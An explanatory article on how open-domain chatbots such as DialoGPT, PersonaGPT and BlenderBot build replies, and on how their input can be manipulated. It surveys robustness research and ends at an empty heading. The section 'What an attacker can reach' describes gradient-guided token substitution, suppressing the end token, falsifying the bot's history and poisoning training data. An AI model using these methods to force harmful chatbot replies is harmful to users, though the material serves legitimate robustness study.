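# DialoGPT, PersonaGPT and BlenderBot: how pre-trained chatbots generate replies and how their input can be manipulated

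## How these chatbots turn a conversation into a reply

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language about whatever its user brings up, unlike a program that only books flights or resets passwords. The earliest famous one, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of the 1960s, matched the user's sentences against hand-written rules. Later programs searched a collection of human utterances for the one that best fitted the conversation. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki, 2022) lists mostly systems in which a neural network composes a new reply piece by piece, sometimes after a search step.

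Between 2019 and 2023, researchers built such chatbots by training large language models on online conversations. DialoGPT, PersonaGPT and BlenderBot are the best known of those whose trained networks anyone can download. This made them convenient for studying input manipulation, which means choosing or altering any part of what a chatbot receives to make its replies worse or harmful. An attacker might swap two words in a question, add a sentence to the chatbot's character description, or post abusive text where developers will collect it for the next training run. Whether these attacks work depends on what the network receives and what it computes from that input.

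### Tokens, attention and next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are character strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or mistyped word is split into several. DialoGPT has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while the larger BlenderBot models have about 8,000 and so tend to need more tokens for the same sentence. The vocabulary also contains special tokens that don't represent ordinary text. The most important one here is the end token, which ends the reply when the model generates it.

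The network turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. This type of network is a transformer, and its central operation is attention. For every token, a layer computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

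$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors. Attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "dog" thirty tokens earlier. The weights depend on the tokens and their positions, and the formula has no term for who wrote them.

The model predicts the next token by using the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Training compares these predictions with the tokens that come next in human text and adjusts the network to make those tokens slightly more probable. To write a reply, a program gets the next token from the model, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

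DialoGPT and PersonaGPT are decoder-only models. Context and reply form one sequence, and one stack of layers processes all of it. (The context is everything the model has before it replies: the earlier turns, the current message, and any persona or retrieved text.) A mask sets the attention weight of all later tokens to zero, so each position draws only on what precedes it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, write the dialogue so far as S = x₁, …, xₘ and the reply as T = xₘ₊₁, …, x_N. The probability of the reply is then a product:

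$$p(T|S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Suppose someone asks about pets, and one possible reply is "yes, two." The model might give "yes" an invented probability of 0.4, the comma 0.9, "two" 0.3, the full stop 0.8 and the end token 0.9. These multiply to give the whole reply a probability of about 0.078. Each probability depends on all the tokens before it, so changing one token in the context can change all five, and changing the first word of the reply changes the four that follow.

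The same formula covers a whole conversation. For a thread with turns T₁ to T_K, Zhang and colleagues train on p(T_K, …, T₂ | T₁), which is the product of the probabilities of each turn given all the turns before it. The model is trained to predict every turn after the first, whoever wrote it, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between the bot and the user.

BlenderBot, T5 and BART are encoder-decoder models, which many papers call seq2seq. An encoder processes the context first, without a mask, so that the vector of each context token draws on the tokens after it as well as those before it. A second network, the decoder, then generates the reply. At every step it attends both to the reply so far and to the encoder's output. In Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the quantity that training minimises is

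$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the context and y the reply. This is the product above again, in logarithms and with the sign reversed. The encoder-decoder design does draw a line that the decoder-only design lacks, between context and reply. It draws none inside the context, where the persona, the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier messages all sit together.

### The models and their training data

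Microsoft released DialoGPT in 2019. Zhang and colleagues used the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's general text generator from the same year, and trained models of three sizes, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) in 12, 24 and 36 layers respectively. The models that started with GPT-2's trained parameters performed best. The training data came from Reddit discussions from 2005 to 2017. A Reddit discussion branches like a tree, and each path from the opening post to a final comment became one training conversation. Filtering left 147 million conversations, with about 1.8 billion words in total. The filters removed conversations that contained web links or were longer than 200 words, replies that did not appear to be in English, many very bland replies, and replies that matched a blocklist of offensive phrases. They also removed whole forums with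 a reputation for offensive content.

On the project page, Microsoft reports a test in which human judges compared a reply from the 345M DialoGPT model with a human reply and picked the more human-like one. They chose DialoGPT's reply 45% of the time, nearly as often as the human one (50%). The test covered only single replies, not back-and-forth conversation, and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

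PersonaGPT, from 2021, is a by-product of another project. In *Persona Authentication through Generative Dialogue*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a program that questions a chatbot to find out its persona, the few plain sentences in the context that describe who the chatbot is supposed to be. They needed a chatbot that kept to its persona, so they fine-tuned an existing model, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. They used PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which paid crowdworkers got to know each other while playing roles from short descriptions. It is unclear which model they started from. The paper names the medium-sized GPT-2, but the Hugging Face download page, *A conversational agent with many personalities (PersonaGPT)*, names the medium-sized DialoGPT. Both have the same architecture, so PersonaGPT computes a reply the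 same way in either case. The starting model does matter for tracing an offensive reply to its source, because only DialoGPT had already been trained on the Reddit data.

Facebook released the first BlenderBot in April 2020, in sizes of 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. In Meta AI's *state of the art open source chatbot*, the announcement, the company called it the largest open-domain chatbot so far. Most of the network sits on the generating side. The 2.7B model has 2 encoder layers against 24 decoder layers, and the 9.4B model 4 against 32; only the 90M model is even, with 8 of each. Training had two stages. Roller and colleagues first used 1.5 billion Reddit comments, up to July 2019, with each comment as the reply to the thread above it. They then fine-tuned on four much smaller sets of crowdworker conversations:

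- ConvAI2, a version of PersonaChat, with 140,000 utterances
- Empathetic Dialogues, 50,000 utterances, in which one speaker describes an emotional situation and the other listens
- Wizard of Wikipedia, 194,000 utterances on set topics
- Blended Skill Talk, 76,000 utterances that mix the other three

Roller and colleagues added the second stage because Reddit threads are group discussions, and they wanted two-way conversation with more personality, knowledge and empathy. The crowdworkers also had instructions to avoid toxic language, which Reddit users did not. People compared logs of the 2.7B model's chats with logs of two humans chatting, and 49% of the time they chose the model as the one they would rather talk to for a long conversation. Roller and colleagues warned against reading this as near-human ability because the chats were short, began with "Hi!" and stayed on shallow subjects.

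Google's T5 and Facebook's BART, both from 2019, are general encoder-decoder models trained mainly to restore text with parts missing or scrambled. To turn either into a chatbot, a researcher must fine-tune it on dialogue, and ParlAI, Facebook's toolkit for training and testing dialogue models, has ready-made ways of doing so. ParlAI's *Hugging Face* page lists T5 in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and gives a command that fine-tunes the 770-million-parameter version in a single pass over ConvAI2. ParlAI's *Fusion in Decoder (FiD)* page documents agents that look up text before replying and use BART as their default generator. Two studies of "a BART chatbot" may therefore be testing quite different networks, and their results under attack may not agree.

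Microsoft no longer maintains DialoGPT's project page and recommends its successor, GODEL, to everyone except those who need the old model to reproduce earlier results. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GODEL*, version 1.1 of GODEL appeared in October 2022 and was trained on 551 million Reddit dialogues and 5 million instruction-based and knowledge-based ones. Facebook's ParlAI lists BlenderBot 2, which has internet search and long-term memory, and BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters. General assistants that follow instructions have since replaced this whole family of chatbots in everyday use. The main reason to run the old models now is to reproduce or extend earlier experiments. They are small, their weights can still be downloaded, and much of their training recipe is public.

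### One conversation in three formats

In this example, a chatbot has a two-sentence persona: it has two dogs, and it works nights as a nurse. The user asks how its day was, the chatbot answers that it has just come home from the hospital, and the user then asks about pets. The table shows what each model receives before it generates its second reply. Words in italics stand for special tokens or spacing; everything else is ordinary text.

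| Model | The context as one sequence |
|---|---|
| DialoGPT | i have two dogs. i work nights as a nurse. *end* hi, how was your day? *end* long. i just got home from the hospital. *end* do you have any pets? *end* |
| PersonaGPT | *second persona* i have two dogs. *end* i work nights as a nurse. *end* *separator* *start of history* hi, how was your day? *end* long. i just got home from the hospital. *end* do you have any pets? *end* |
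| BlenderBot | i have two dogs. i work nights as a nurse. *two spaces* hi, how was your day? *two spaces* long. i just got home from the hospital. *two spaces* do you have any pets? *end* |

DialoGPT's format has no place for a persona. A developer who wants one can only put it at the front as though it were an earlier turn, as in the table, and the model cannot distinguish it from one. Microsoft's sample code puts an end token after each user message, appends the message to the history, and passes the entire history to the model at every turn. Only the alternation of turns indicates who is speaking, and it is unreliable because the Reddit threads in the training data could have any number of participants. The training script has a setting that can give different types of token different vectors, but by default it assigns every token the same type.

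In this format, the end token separates turns in the context and stops the reply in the output. ParlAI's example of fine-tuning DialoGPT on ConvAI2 instead uses a line break between turns.

PersonaGPT's format has more structure. Tang and colleagues added one special token to introduce the persona of whoever speaks in the odd-numbered turns, a second for the speaker in the even-numbered turns, and another to mark where the history begins. In the example the user speaks first, so the chatbot has the even turns and its persona follows the second token. (Two further tokens enclose a short instruction such as "ask about pets", which the questioning program uses.)

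Some evidence suggests that this helps. In 100 conversations of eight turns each, people who knew the persona rated how much of it the chatbot had expressed correctly, on a scale from 1 to 5. PersonaGPT averaged 3.03, and a DialoGPT that Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same PersonaChat data averaged 1.15. The special tokens may not explain the whole difference, because PersonaGPT was also trained further on conversations with people. A marker in front of the persona also does not secure it. If the user types "you have two cats", these words enter the sequence as the same kind of tokens as the sentence about the dogs.

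BlenderBot's input has the least structure of the three. Roller and colleagues simply join the persona and the history. In its training command, ParlAI separates turns with two spaces and adds one end token after the last turn. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* shows much the same format for a 400M version of BlenderBot, but with an extra space before each user message, which is the only sign of who said what.

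BlenderBot also has a hard limit of 128 tokens of context. The example fits, at about 40 tokens, but a longer chat soon exceeds the limit. In the tests by Roller and colleagues, the 2.7B model's messages averaged 21 tokens and those of its human partners 16, so a persona of a dozen tokens leaves room for about three exchanges. A test conversation of 14 turns comes to roughly 260 tokens, twice the limit. If the software drops the oldest tokens first, as a chat program normally would, it drops the persona first because the persona is at the start of the input.

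DialoGPT can, in principle, handle longer conversations. Microsoft's sample code caps the conversation at 1,000 tokens, but the default training length on the project page is 128 tokens per conversation, so a long chat can far exceed the length of any conversation used to train the model with that setting.

### How present-day templates mark the speakers

Assistants of 2025 and 2026 label speakers much more consistently. A developer passes the conversation as a list of messages, each with the role "user", "assistant" or "system". System messages contain standing instructions on how the model should behave. A chat template then converts the list into text. According to *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's current documentation for the most widely used library for open models, the template puts control tokens around or before the messages and usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's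 turn. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The template organises the input better than PersonaGPT did, but the model still receives a single sequence of tokens and continues it. Hugging Face stated in the earlier edition of its guide that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". Any effect the control tokens have comes from training, and the choice of tokens is arbitrary. Two models in the current guide come from the same base model, but one marks the beginning and end of user messages and leaves the assistant's unmarked, while the other has a token for each speaker. Either model performs much worse when given the other's marks.

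Defending a chatbot has become easier in two ways. First, a control token is a separate entry in the vocabulary, so carefully written software can prevent a user from producing one by typing its name. Second, a company can train a model to follow the system message over the user's when the two conflict. But this priority is a learned tendency, and it can fail on inputs the training did not cover. DialoGPT and BlenderBot never learned this tendency because their formats had no system message.

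### From probabilities to a reply

The network produces probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into a reply. The choice of decoding procedure affects these chatbots about as much as anything in the network does.

Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, but it often misses the most probable reply. Suppose that after the question about pets the model gives "i" a probability of 0.5 and "yes" 0.4. Greedy search takes "i". If the best continuation, "have", then has a probability of 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.25. After "yes", a comma might have had a probability of 0.9, giving that pair 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished replies at once. At each step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, scores the results, and keeps the best few. A beam of width two would have kept both "i" and "yes" and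 found the better pair. Zhang et al. and Roller et al. both used a width of ten.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Top-k sampling first keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, which prevents the occasional absurd choice. The sample code for PersonaGPT sets k to 10 and trims the list further, to the smallest group of tokens that together account for 92% of the probability.

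Whether a chatbot uses search or sampling affects how an attack's success is measured. Greedy and beam search always return the same reply to the same context, so a manipulated message either works every time or never works. Under sampling, the message works some fraction of the time, and an attacker who can resend it gets another chance.

Zhang and colleagues found that beam search raised DialoGPT's BLEU scores. BLEU measures how many word sequences a generated reply shares with reference replies, which are the human replies in the dataset. On their Reddit test set, the 345M model's score for sequences of up to four words rose from 4.56% to 7.92%, while the human replies they had held out for comparison scored 7.48%. They attribute the model's higher score to its producing something near the average of all the possible replies, which resembles the references more than one particular person's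 reply does, rather than to its being more human-like than people. This is a reason for caution with any study that measures the damage from an attack by a drop in BLEU.

Average replies are also dull ones. Against this, Zhang and colleagues trained a second 345M model to run backwards: given a reply, it predicts the message that came before. They generated 16 candidate replies by top-k sampling, with k at 10, and chose the one from which the backward model could best predict the user's message:

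$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_{T \in \{T_1,\dots,T_{16}\}} p_{\text{backward}}(S \mid T)$$

"I don't know" could follow almost any message, so the backward model can't easily predict the message from it and gives it a low score. A reply about two dogs scores higher because it suggests that the message was a question about pets. On the same test set, using the backward model raised the share of distinct two-word sequences from 26% to 46% but slightly lowered the BLEU score.

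Zhang and colleagues also tried to train DialoGPT directly, by reinforcement learning, to maximise the backward probability. The model soon collapsed into repeating the user's message, because nothing predicts a message better than a copy of it. The score was still useful for choosing among 16 replies that the model had already generated.

For BlenderBot, Roller and colleagues took a cruder approach and set the probability of the end token to zero until the reply had reached 20 tokens. Beam search favours short replies, and without this minimum the 2.7B model averaged 9.5 tokens, while people chatting with each other averaged 18. With the minimum, the model's average rose to 21.3, which shows that the search usually stopped as soon as it could. Raters compared conversations in which the model played both sides, and preferred those with the minimum length by 83% to 17%. The minimum also changed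 how the same network compared with Meena, a Google chatbot of the same year. When asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long conversation, raters were evenly split without the minimum but chose BlenderBot by 75% to 25% with it.

The second rule limits repetition by forbidding any token that would complete a three-token sequence already used in the reply or in either speaker's earlier turns. Raters preferred this version by 59% to 41%, but the difference was not statistically significant. BlenderBot could still copy the substance of what a user said, and Roller and colleagues noticed that it often did. If a user said they had a dog, for example, it would often claim to have one too.

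All of these rules lie outside the network, and anyone who runs the model can change them. DialoGPT's users had to choose their own because Microsoft withheld its decoding program, saying that the model occasionally produced offensive replies. Other people wrote decoding programs, and the project page links to several. Two studies of DialoGPT may therefore use networks with identical parameters but test chatbots that reply differently to the same message.

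### What an attacker can reach

The parts of the context often have different authors. The user writes the current message and can put anything in it. The user also writes half of the history, and may use several harmless-looking turns to set up a later manipulation.

The chatbot's side of the history can also be falsified. In Microsoft's sample code, the history is a list of token numbers that the program passes back to the model each time, and the model keeps no record of which ones it generated. Whoever controls the program can therefore insert a reply that the chatbot never gave, and the next reply will build on it. Present-day templates offer a similar feature for convenience, letting a developer write the opening words of the assistant's message and have the model continue from there. An ordinary website visitor normally cannot do either of these things, so it matters what access each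 published attack assumes.

A persona usually comes from the developer, though a service may let its users write their own. Retrieved text comes from third parties who never talk to the chatbot. Roller and colleagues tested variants of BlenderBot 1 that added a retrieved human utterance or a sentence from Wikipedia to the context before generating a reply. BlenderBot 2 can also search the internet, so anyone with a web page could contribute text to its context.

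An attacker can reach the training data before any other part of the system. Placing harmful examples in that data is called data poisoning, and here the main source was a public forum where anybody could post. The filters on DialoGPT's data caught listed phrases and listed forums, so they would have missed a harmful comment that was politely worded and posted in a reputable forum. However, the attacker has to act before data collection ends and cannot be sure that one comment among 1.5 billion will have any effect.

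Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights. The attacker picks a reply that the chatbot should never give, uses the product formula to compute its exact probability in the current context, and calculates the gradient, which shows how that probability would respond to a small change in each input vector. Because text can only be changed by replacing one token with another, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements and runs the model on each to see which works best. The same method can also keep the end token improbable, which makes the reply run on.

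In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the replies and has to work by trial and error, sending a message, scoring the reply, then altering the message and sending it again. This takes more attempts than a white-box attack, and the service's operator can see each one. But the attack also has to get past everything between the network and the user, including the decoding rules and any output filter, so a success is better evidence of how the product behaves in use.

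The white-box setting is realistic for DialoGPT, PersonaGPT and BlenderBot 1 because anyone can download their weights. If an assistant's weights are private, an outsider has to work from its replies alone, or search for an attack on a public model and try the same text on the private one.

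## What counts as a robustness failure in dialogue

An attack on a chatbot works if it makes the replies worse, so a researcher has to tell worse replies from merely different ones. This is hard because almost any message has many good replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to report a break-in. The other speaker could ask for the address, ask what is missing, or ask whether anyone is hurt. If a small change to the message makes a chatbot switch from one of these questions to another, the chatbot hasn't made an error.

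### Scores that compare replies with human ones

The usual shortcut is to compare the chatbot's reply with reference replies. Three scores are common:

- BLEU, introduced earlier, measures how much of the generated reply occurs in a reference.
- ROUGE turns this around and measures how much of the reference occurs in the generated reply.
- METEOR matches single words, accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word, and lowers the score if the matches are out of order.

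All three metrics mostly count the words a reply shares with a reference reply. Suppose the reference reply to a question about pets is "i have two dogs". The reply "i have no dogs" shares three of its four words, while "yes, a beagle and a poodle" shares none.

Human replies can also score badly on these metrics. Zhang and colleagues used a test set of 2,208 Reddit conversations, each with at least six human replies. They used five as references and scored a sixth as though a chatbot had written it. The 345M DialoGPT with beam search scored 6.05% on BLEU for sequences of up to four words, against 3.13% for the human replies, and 9.29% on METEOR, against 8.31%. As on their larger Reddit test set, the model scored higher by writing something near the average of the possible replies. The human replies were more varied, with 67% of their two-word sequences distinct, against 51% of DialoGPT's.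 An attack that pushed DialoGPT towards an odd but sensible reply could therefore lower its BLEU score, while one that pushed it towards a safe, empty reply might barely change the score.

Counting distinct sequences doesn't solve the problem. In *Learning from Perturbations*, Zhou, Li and Li (2021) tested a backward model like the one DialoGPT used to choose among candidate replies. On everyday conversations, it raised their chatbot's score for distinct two-word sequences by about half, but it also doubled the overlap between the reply and the user's last message. When asked what it had done with a man in a bar last night, the chatbot replied that it had done nothing with him in the bar last night. People who talked to the chatbot rated its diversity at 3.02 out of 5, no better than the 3.05 without the backward model.

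### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) named two opposite failures. A model is over-sensitive if its reply changes when the meaning of the message has not, and over-stable if its reply stays the same when the meaning has changed. A chatbot that answered "I don't know" to everything would never be over-sensitive, so a study that tests only for over-sensitivity will rate some useless chatbots as robust.

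Niu and Bansal ran their main tests on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. One model, VHRED, was a recurrent network, which reads text a word at a time and updates an internal summary. The other, Reranking-RL, was trained with reinforcement learning to avoid replies that would suit any message. Niu and Bansal scored each reply on the technical verbs and nouns it shared with the reference reply, such as "install" or "root". Their score, F1, combines the share of the reply's technical terms that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's technical terms that appear in the reply.

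They then altered the messages. Five "should-not-change" alterations roughly kept the meaning, and two "should-change" alterations reversed or changed it. The table shows VHRED's results. The last column compares the replies before and after the alteration by averaging the word vectors in each reply. A value of 1 means the two averages point in the same direction.

| Alteration | F1, verbs (%) | F1, nouns (%) | Similarity of replies |
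|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 | – |
| *Should not change the reply* | | | |
| Swap neighbouring words | 6.10 | 3.42 | 0.71 |
| Drop common words such as "the" | 5.49 | 3.44 | 0.50 |
| Replace words with paraphrases | 5.38 | 3.18 | 0.58 |
| Rewrite sentences with a paraphrasing model | 4.25 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Add grammar errors | 5.60 | 3.09 | 0.58 |
| *Should change the reply* | | | |
| Negate the first verb | 6.06 | 3.42 | 0.69 |
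| Replace a word with its antonym | 5.85 | 3.56 | 0.66 |

Every should-not-change alteration except the swap significantly lowered at least one of VHRED's scores. Rewriting whole sentences lowered them the most, though some of the drop may come from inaccurate paraphrases, since human raters gave the paraphrasing model's output only 3.26 out of 5 for faithfulness. The scores are low even on unaltered messages, because a support question can have many useful answers and the reference contains only one of them.

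For the should-change alterations, a good model's score should fall, because the reference answers a question the user is no longer asking. Neither model's scores changed significantly. Niu and Bansal conclude that both models ignored the change in meaning, but the similarity column complicates this. VHRED's replies did change after a negation, about as much as after a harmless swap of neighbouring words and less than after a grammar error. Reranking-RL shows the same pattern, with similarities of 0.81 for negation, 0.86 for swaps and 0.74 for grammar errors. How much the replies changed had little to do with how much the meaning had changed. A test that only checks whether the reply is word for word the same would miss this.

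Niu and Bansal next trained the models on altered messages, a method called adversarial training. For the should-not-change alterations, they paired each altered message with the original human reply. VHRED's verb score on rewritten sentences rose from 4.25% to 5.89%, almost its normal level. Training on all five kinds of alteration at once also raised its scores on unaltered messages, to 6.74% for verbs and 3.97% for nouns. Human raters preferred the resulting replies to the old ones by 49% to 28%.

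The should-change alterations needed a different penalty, because the original reply is now the wrong one. For a message *s*, its altered version *a* and the original reply *t*, they added

$$\max\big(0,\; M + \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid s)\big)$$

to the training loss. The penalty disappears only when the reply is more probable after the original message than after the altered one, by a margin *M* of 0.1. This worked as intended on the scores. VHRED's verb score on negated messages fell from 6.06% to 5.01%, and its score on normal messages held steady. Raters, however, preferred the untrained version by 41% to 34%. With only 100 comparisons that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that users would have noticed an improvement.

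In another test, two copies of the chatbot DynoNet each had a private list of people and had to find the one person on both lists by chatting. They succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word of the chat except the names of schools, companies and the like with random words, the success rate was 95%. When they randomised those names as well, it was still 82%, because each copy also received the other's guesses. DynoNet would have passed any test of robustness to paraphrase, but only because it used nothing in the sentences except the names. Swapping in misleading names lowered its success rate to 77%, so it could still be manipulated through them.

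Unlike the original VHRED, the later chatbots DialoGPT and BlenderBot have tokenizers that split rare words into pieces, which may have helped them handle grammar errors. When Niu and Bansal gave VHRED such a tokenizer, grammar errors no longer lowered its scores significantly, even without adversarial training. The change did not help with negation, which is a matter of meaning rather than spelling.

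### How much of the history the models use

The same idea works for the earlier turns of a conversation. If someone scrambles the history and the model's predictions stay the same, the model was making little use of whatever the scrambling destroyed. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, measured this by perplexity. For a human reply of *m* tokens and a context *x*, perplexity is

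$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is computed without generating a reply, so decoding does not affect it, but it still depends on one human reply per context.

Sankar and colleagues trained three encoder-decoder models from scratch: a recurrent model (an LSTM), a recurrent model with attention, and a small two-layer transformer. They damaged the dialogue history in ten different ways in four datasets. The table shows some of the results for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

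| History | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (perplexity) | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Only the last utterance kept | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Last utterance removed | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Utterances in reverse order | +4.04 | +3.31 | +1.25 |
| Nouns removed | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |
| Words shuffled within each utterance | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |

The transformer predicted human replies best and used the order of the history least. Shuffling the words in every utterance barely affected it, raising its perplexity by 0.01 on PersonaChat. Across all 40 combinations of damage type and dataset, the LSTM with attention was the most sensitive model in 24 and the transformer in 6. But the transformer did use earlier utterances. When the models were given only the last utterance, its predictions worsened more than the plain LSTM's on every dataset except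 PersonaChat. It seems to have used which words occurred earlier but made little use of their order or speaker.

Low sensitivity to earlier turns isn't always a fault, because a person can often answer the last message without knowing what came before. *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) found that, for programs that carry out requests, most examples didn't need even two turns of history. The program's output matched the reference output exactly 78.6% of the time with one turn and 84.5% with four. On a subset of examples chosen because they refer to earlier turns, the figures were 40.7% with one turn and 83.0% with three. So an average over ordinary conversations can hide a serious weakness in the few places where the history matters.

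The 2019 figures don't apply directly to DialoGPT or BlenderBot, which had far more training. In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and Cho (2019) repeated two of the tests on a larger encoder-decoder transformer, with six layers on each side. When they trained it only on DailyDialog, shuffling the words raised its perplexity by 12%, compared with about 0.5% for the small transformer. When they first trained it on 100 million sentences of news and then on DailyDialog, the rise was 41%. Before any dialogue training, the news model's perplexity rose by 110%. Large-scale training taught the model to use its context, and fine-tuning on a small set of conversations undid part of that.

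He and colleagues recovered some of the loss by mixing news text into the dialogue training, which reduced the rise to 60%. How a model encodes the turns may also matter. *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog, Hierarchical or Non-hierarchical Models?* (2020) applied the same kinds of damage and found that modified hierarchical models, which first encode each utterance separately, made better use of earlier turns.

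### Whether using the history makes a model easier to disturb

A model that doesn't use an earlier turn can't be manipulated through it. This suggests that the training that makes a chatbot better at conversation would also give an attacker more ways to manipulate it.

There is some evidence that greater sensitivity to context makes a chatbot more consistent but also easier to manipulate. In eight-turn conversations, people rated the consistency of He et al.'s standard model at 4.28 and that of their more context-sensitive version at 4.75, although the second model had also retained more knowledge from the news, which may have helped it. He et al. also found that pre-trained models readily gave hostile replies to hostile messages, which they attributed to greater sensitivity to context, "making them easier to manipulate". Their examples are the worst of ten replies to each message, so they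 show that this can happen but not how often.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They rewarded a chatbot during training for the difference

$$R = \log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y \mid X')$$

where *Y* is a reply, *X* the real history and *X′* a damaged one. It is the same comparison as in Niu and Bansal's penalty, applied to the whole history. Generic replies earn little, since they are about as likely after either version. On DailyDialog the average rise in perplexity from damaged history went from 2.71 to 3.69, and raters' scores for consistency went from 2.69 to 3.05 out of 5. Then Zhou and colleagues gave the models histories with synonyms and paraphrases in place of the original wording. Here the rise in perplexity was 0.75 before the training and 0.77 after it.

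A model can therefore become more responsive to the content of the history without becoming more responsive to its wording. But the paraphrases came from automatic tools that were not designed to do harm, whereas DGSlow, an attack from 2023, searches for the most damaging word substitutions. This kind of training also does not protect against a false history, since a model that takes more account of earlier turns will presumably also take more account of invented ones.

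### The lentil soup conversation

Chatbots also forget in ordinary use, when the dialogue history has not been scrambled. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, had one person hold 16 kinds of conversation, such as asking a favour or breaking bad news, once with the 2.7B BlenderBot and once with a human stranger. Judges compared each pair on a scale from −3 (definitely BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely the human). The median coherence score was 3 in 13 of the 16 kinds, and none of the medians favoured BlenderBot. Raters in earlier tests had found BlenderBot about as good to talk to as a person, but those tests asked people to chat about anything. When Doğruöz and Skantze classified 50 such chats with Google's Meena, both annotators labelled 44 of them as small talk, where changing the subject is acceptable.

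In one conversation, the tester offers to teach BlenderBot a soup recipe. BlenderBot accepts and asks what kind of soup. The tester says it is lentil soup and the first step is two cups of lentils. BlenderBot replies that it has never had lentil soup and will have to try it sometime. When the tester asks if it wants to learn how to make it, BlenderBot says yes and asks whether the tester has a favourite recipe to share. The tester points out that this is what they have been talking about, and BlenderBot apologises and asks for the tester's favourite soup recipe. Later it says it would love to try the recipe, confirms that it has pen and paper, and asks for other recipes. When the tester asks again whether it wants the soup recipe, it says no.

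BlenderBot's 128-token input limit explains little of this. If each word or punctuation mark counts as one token, the conversation is about 60 tokens long when the chatbot first ignores the instruction, and about 90 when it asks for a recipe that the tester has already begun to give. Both times the whole exchange should still have been in the input. The final "no" comes about 60 tokens after the chatbot said it would love to try the recipe, so that statement should have been in the input too. The mention of two cups of lentils had probably been cut by the time the tester mentioned pen and paper, and from then on truncation could explain why BlenderBot never returned to the lentils.

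A better explanation for the early failures is that BlenderBot had learned to produce likely replies, and "I've never had lentil soup before" is a likely reply when someone mentions the dish. It also overused stock questions. In Roller and colleagues' logs, the words "do you have" occur 110 times in the model's messages and 6 times in the same number of human messages. Roller and colleagues also noticed that the model often switched topics instead of discussing one in depth, and suspected that this came from training on ConvAI2. Doğruöz and Skantze suggest that the training data may have consisted mostly of small talk.

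The evidence is limited because it comes from only one tester, who knew which partner was the chatbot and had instructions to stick to the topic. Roller and colleagues collected 100 conversations of 28 turns, twice their usual length and far longer than the token limit, and found no significant drop in quality in the second half. BlenderBot could apparently lose the beginning of a conversation without much harm as long as nobody needed it.

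Self-contradiction is easier to study, because a judge can recognise it without a reference reply. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, collected chats between people and the chatbots that Roller and colleagues had compared. In one chat, a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom. The user asks how many kids it has, and it replies that it doesn't have any yet. Only one short message separates the two statements, so truncation can't be the cause. Nie and colleagues add that larger models had not solved the problem, even at BlenderBot's 9.4 billion parameters. Their test set can't be used to estimate how common contradictions are, because they chose its 764 dialogues so that half end in one, and in some dialogues they had told the users to provoke one.

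They also trained a classifier to detect contradictions. The version that worked best on chatbot conversations pairs the latest message with each earlier message from the same speaker and reports the highest contradiction probability among the pairs. This makes it easier to see which statements clash, but the classifier ignores the other speaker's messages. BlenderBot's last answer about the soup begins "No, I don't", and it's impossible to tell what it is denying without the tester's question.

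Provoking a contradiction takes no technical skill. *CDConv* (2022), a study of Chinese chatbots, found that the bots contradict themselves more when the user sends a short, uninformative message, asks about something said earlier, or asks for similar information again. The much larger BlenderBot 3 (175 billion parameters) could also miss contradictions by the user. In an example from *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI* (2023), it misses the contradiction when a user who has been married for five years claims to have met his wife last year. It then asks how the user's show went yesterday, although the user had said the show was tomorrow.

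### Forgetting in the models of 2025 and 2026

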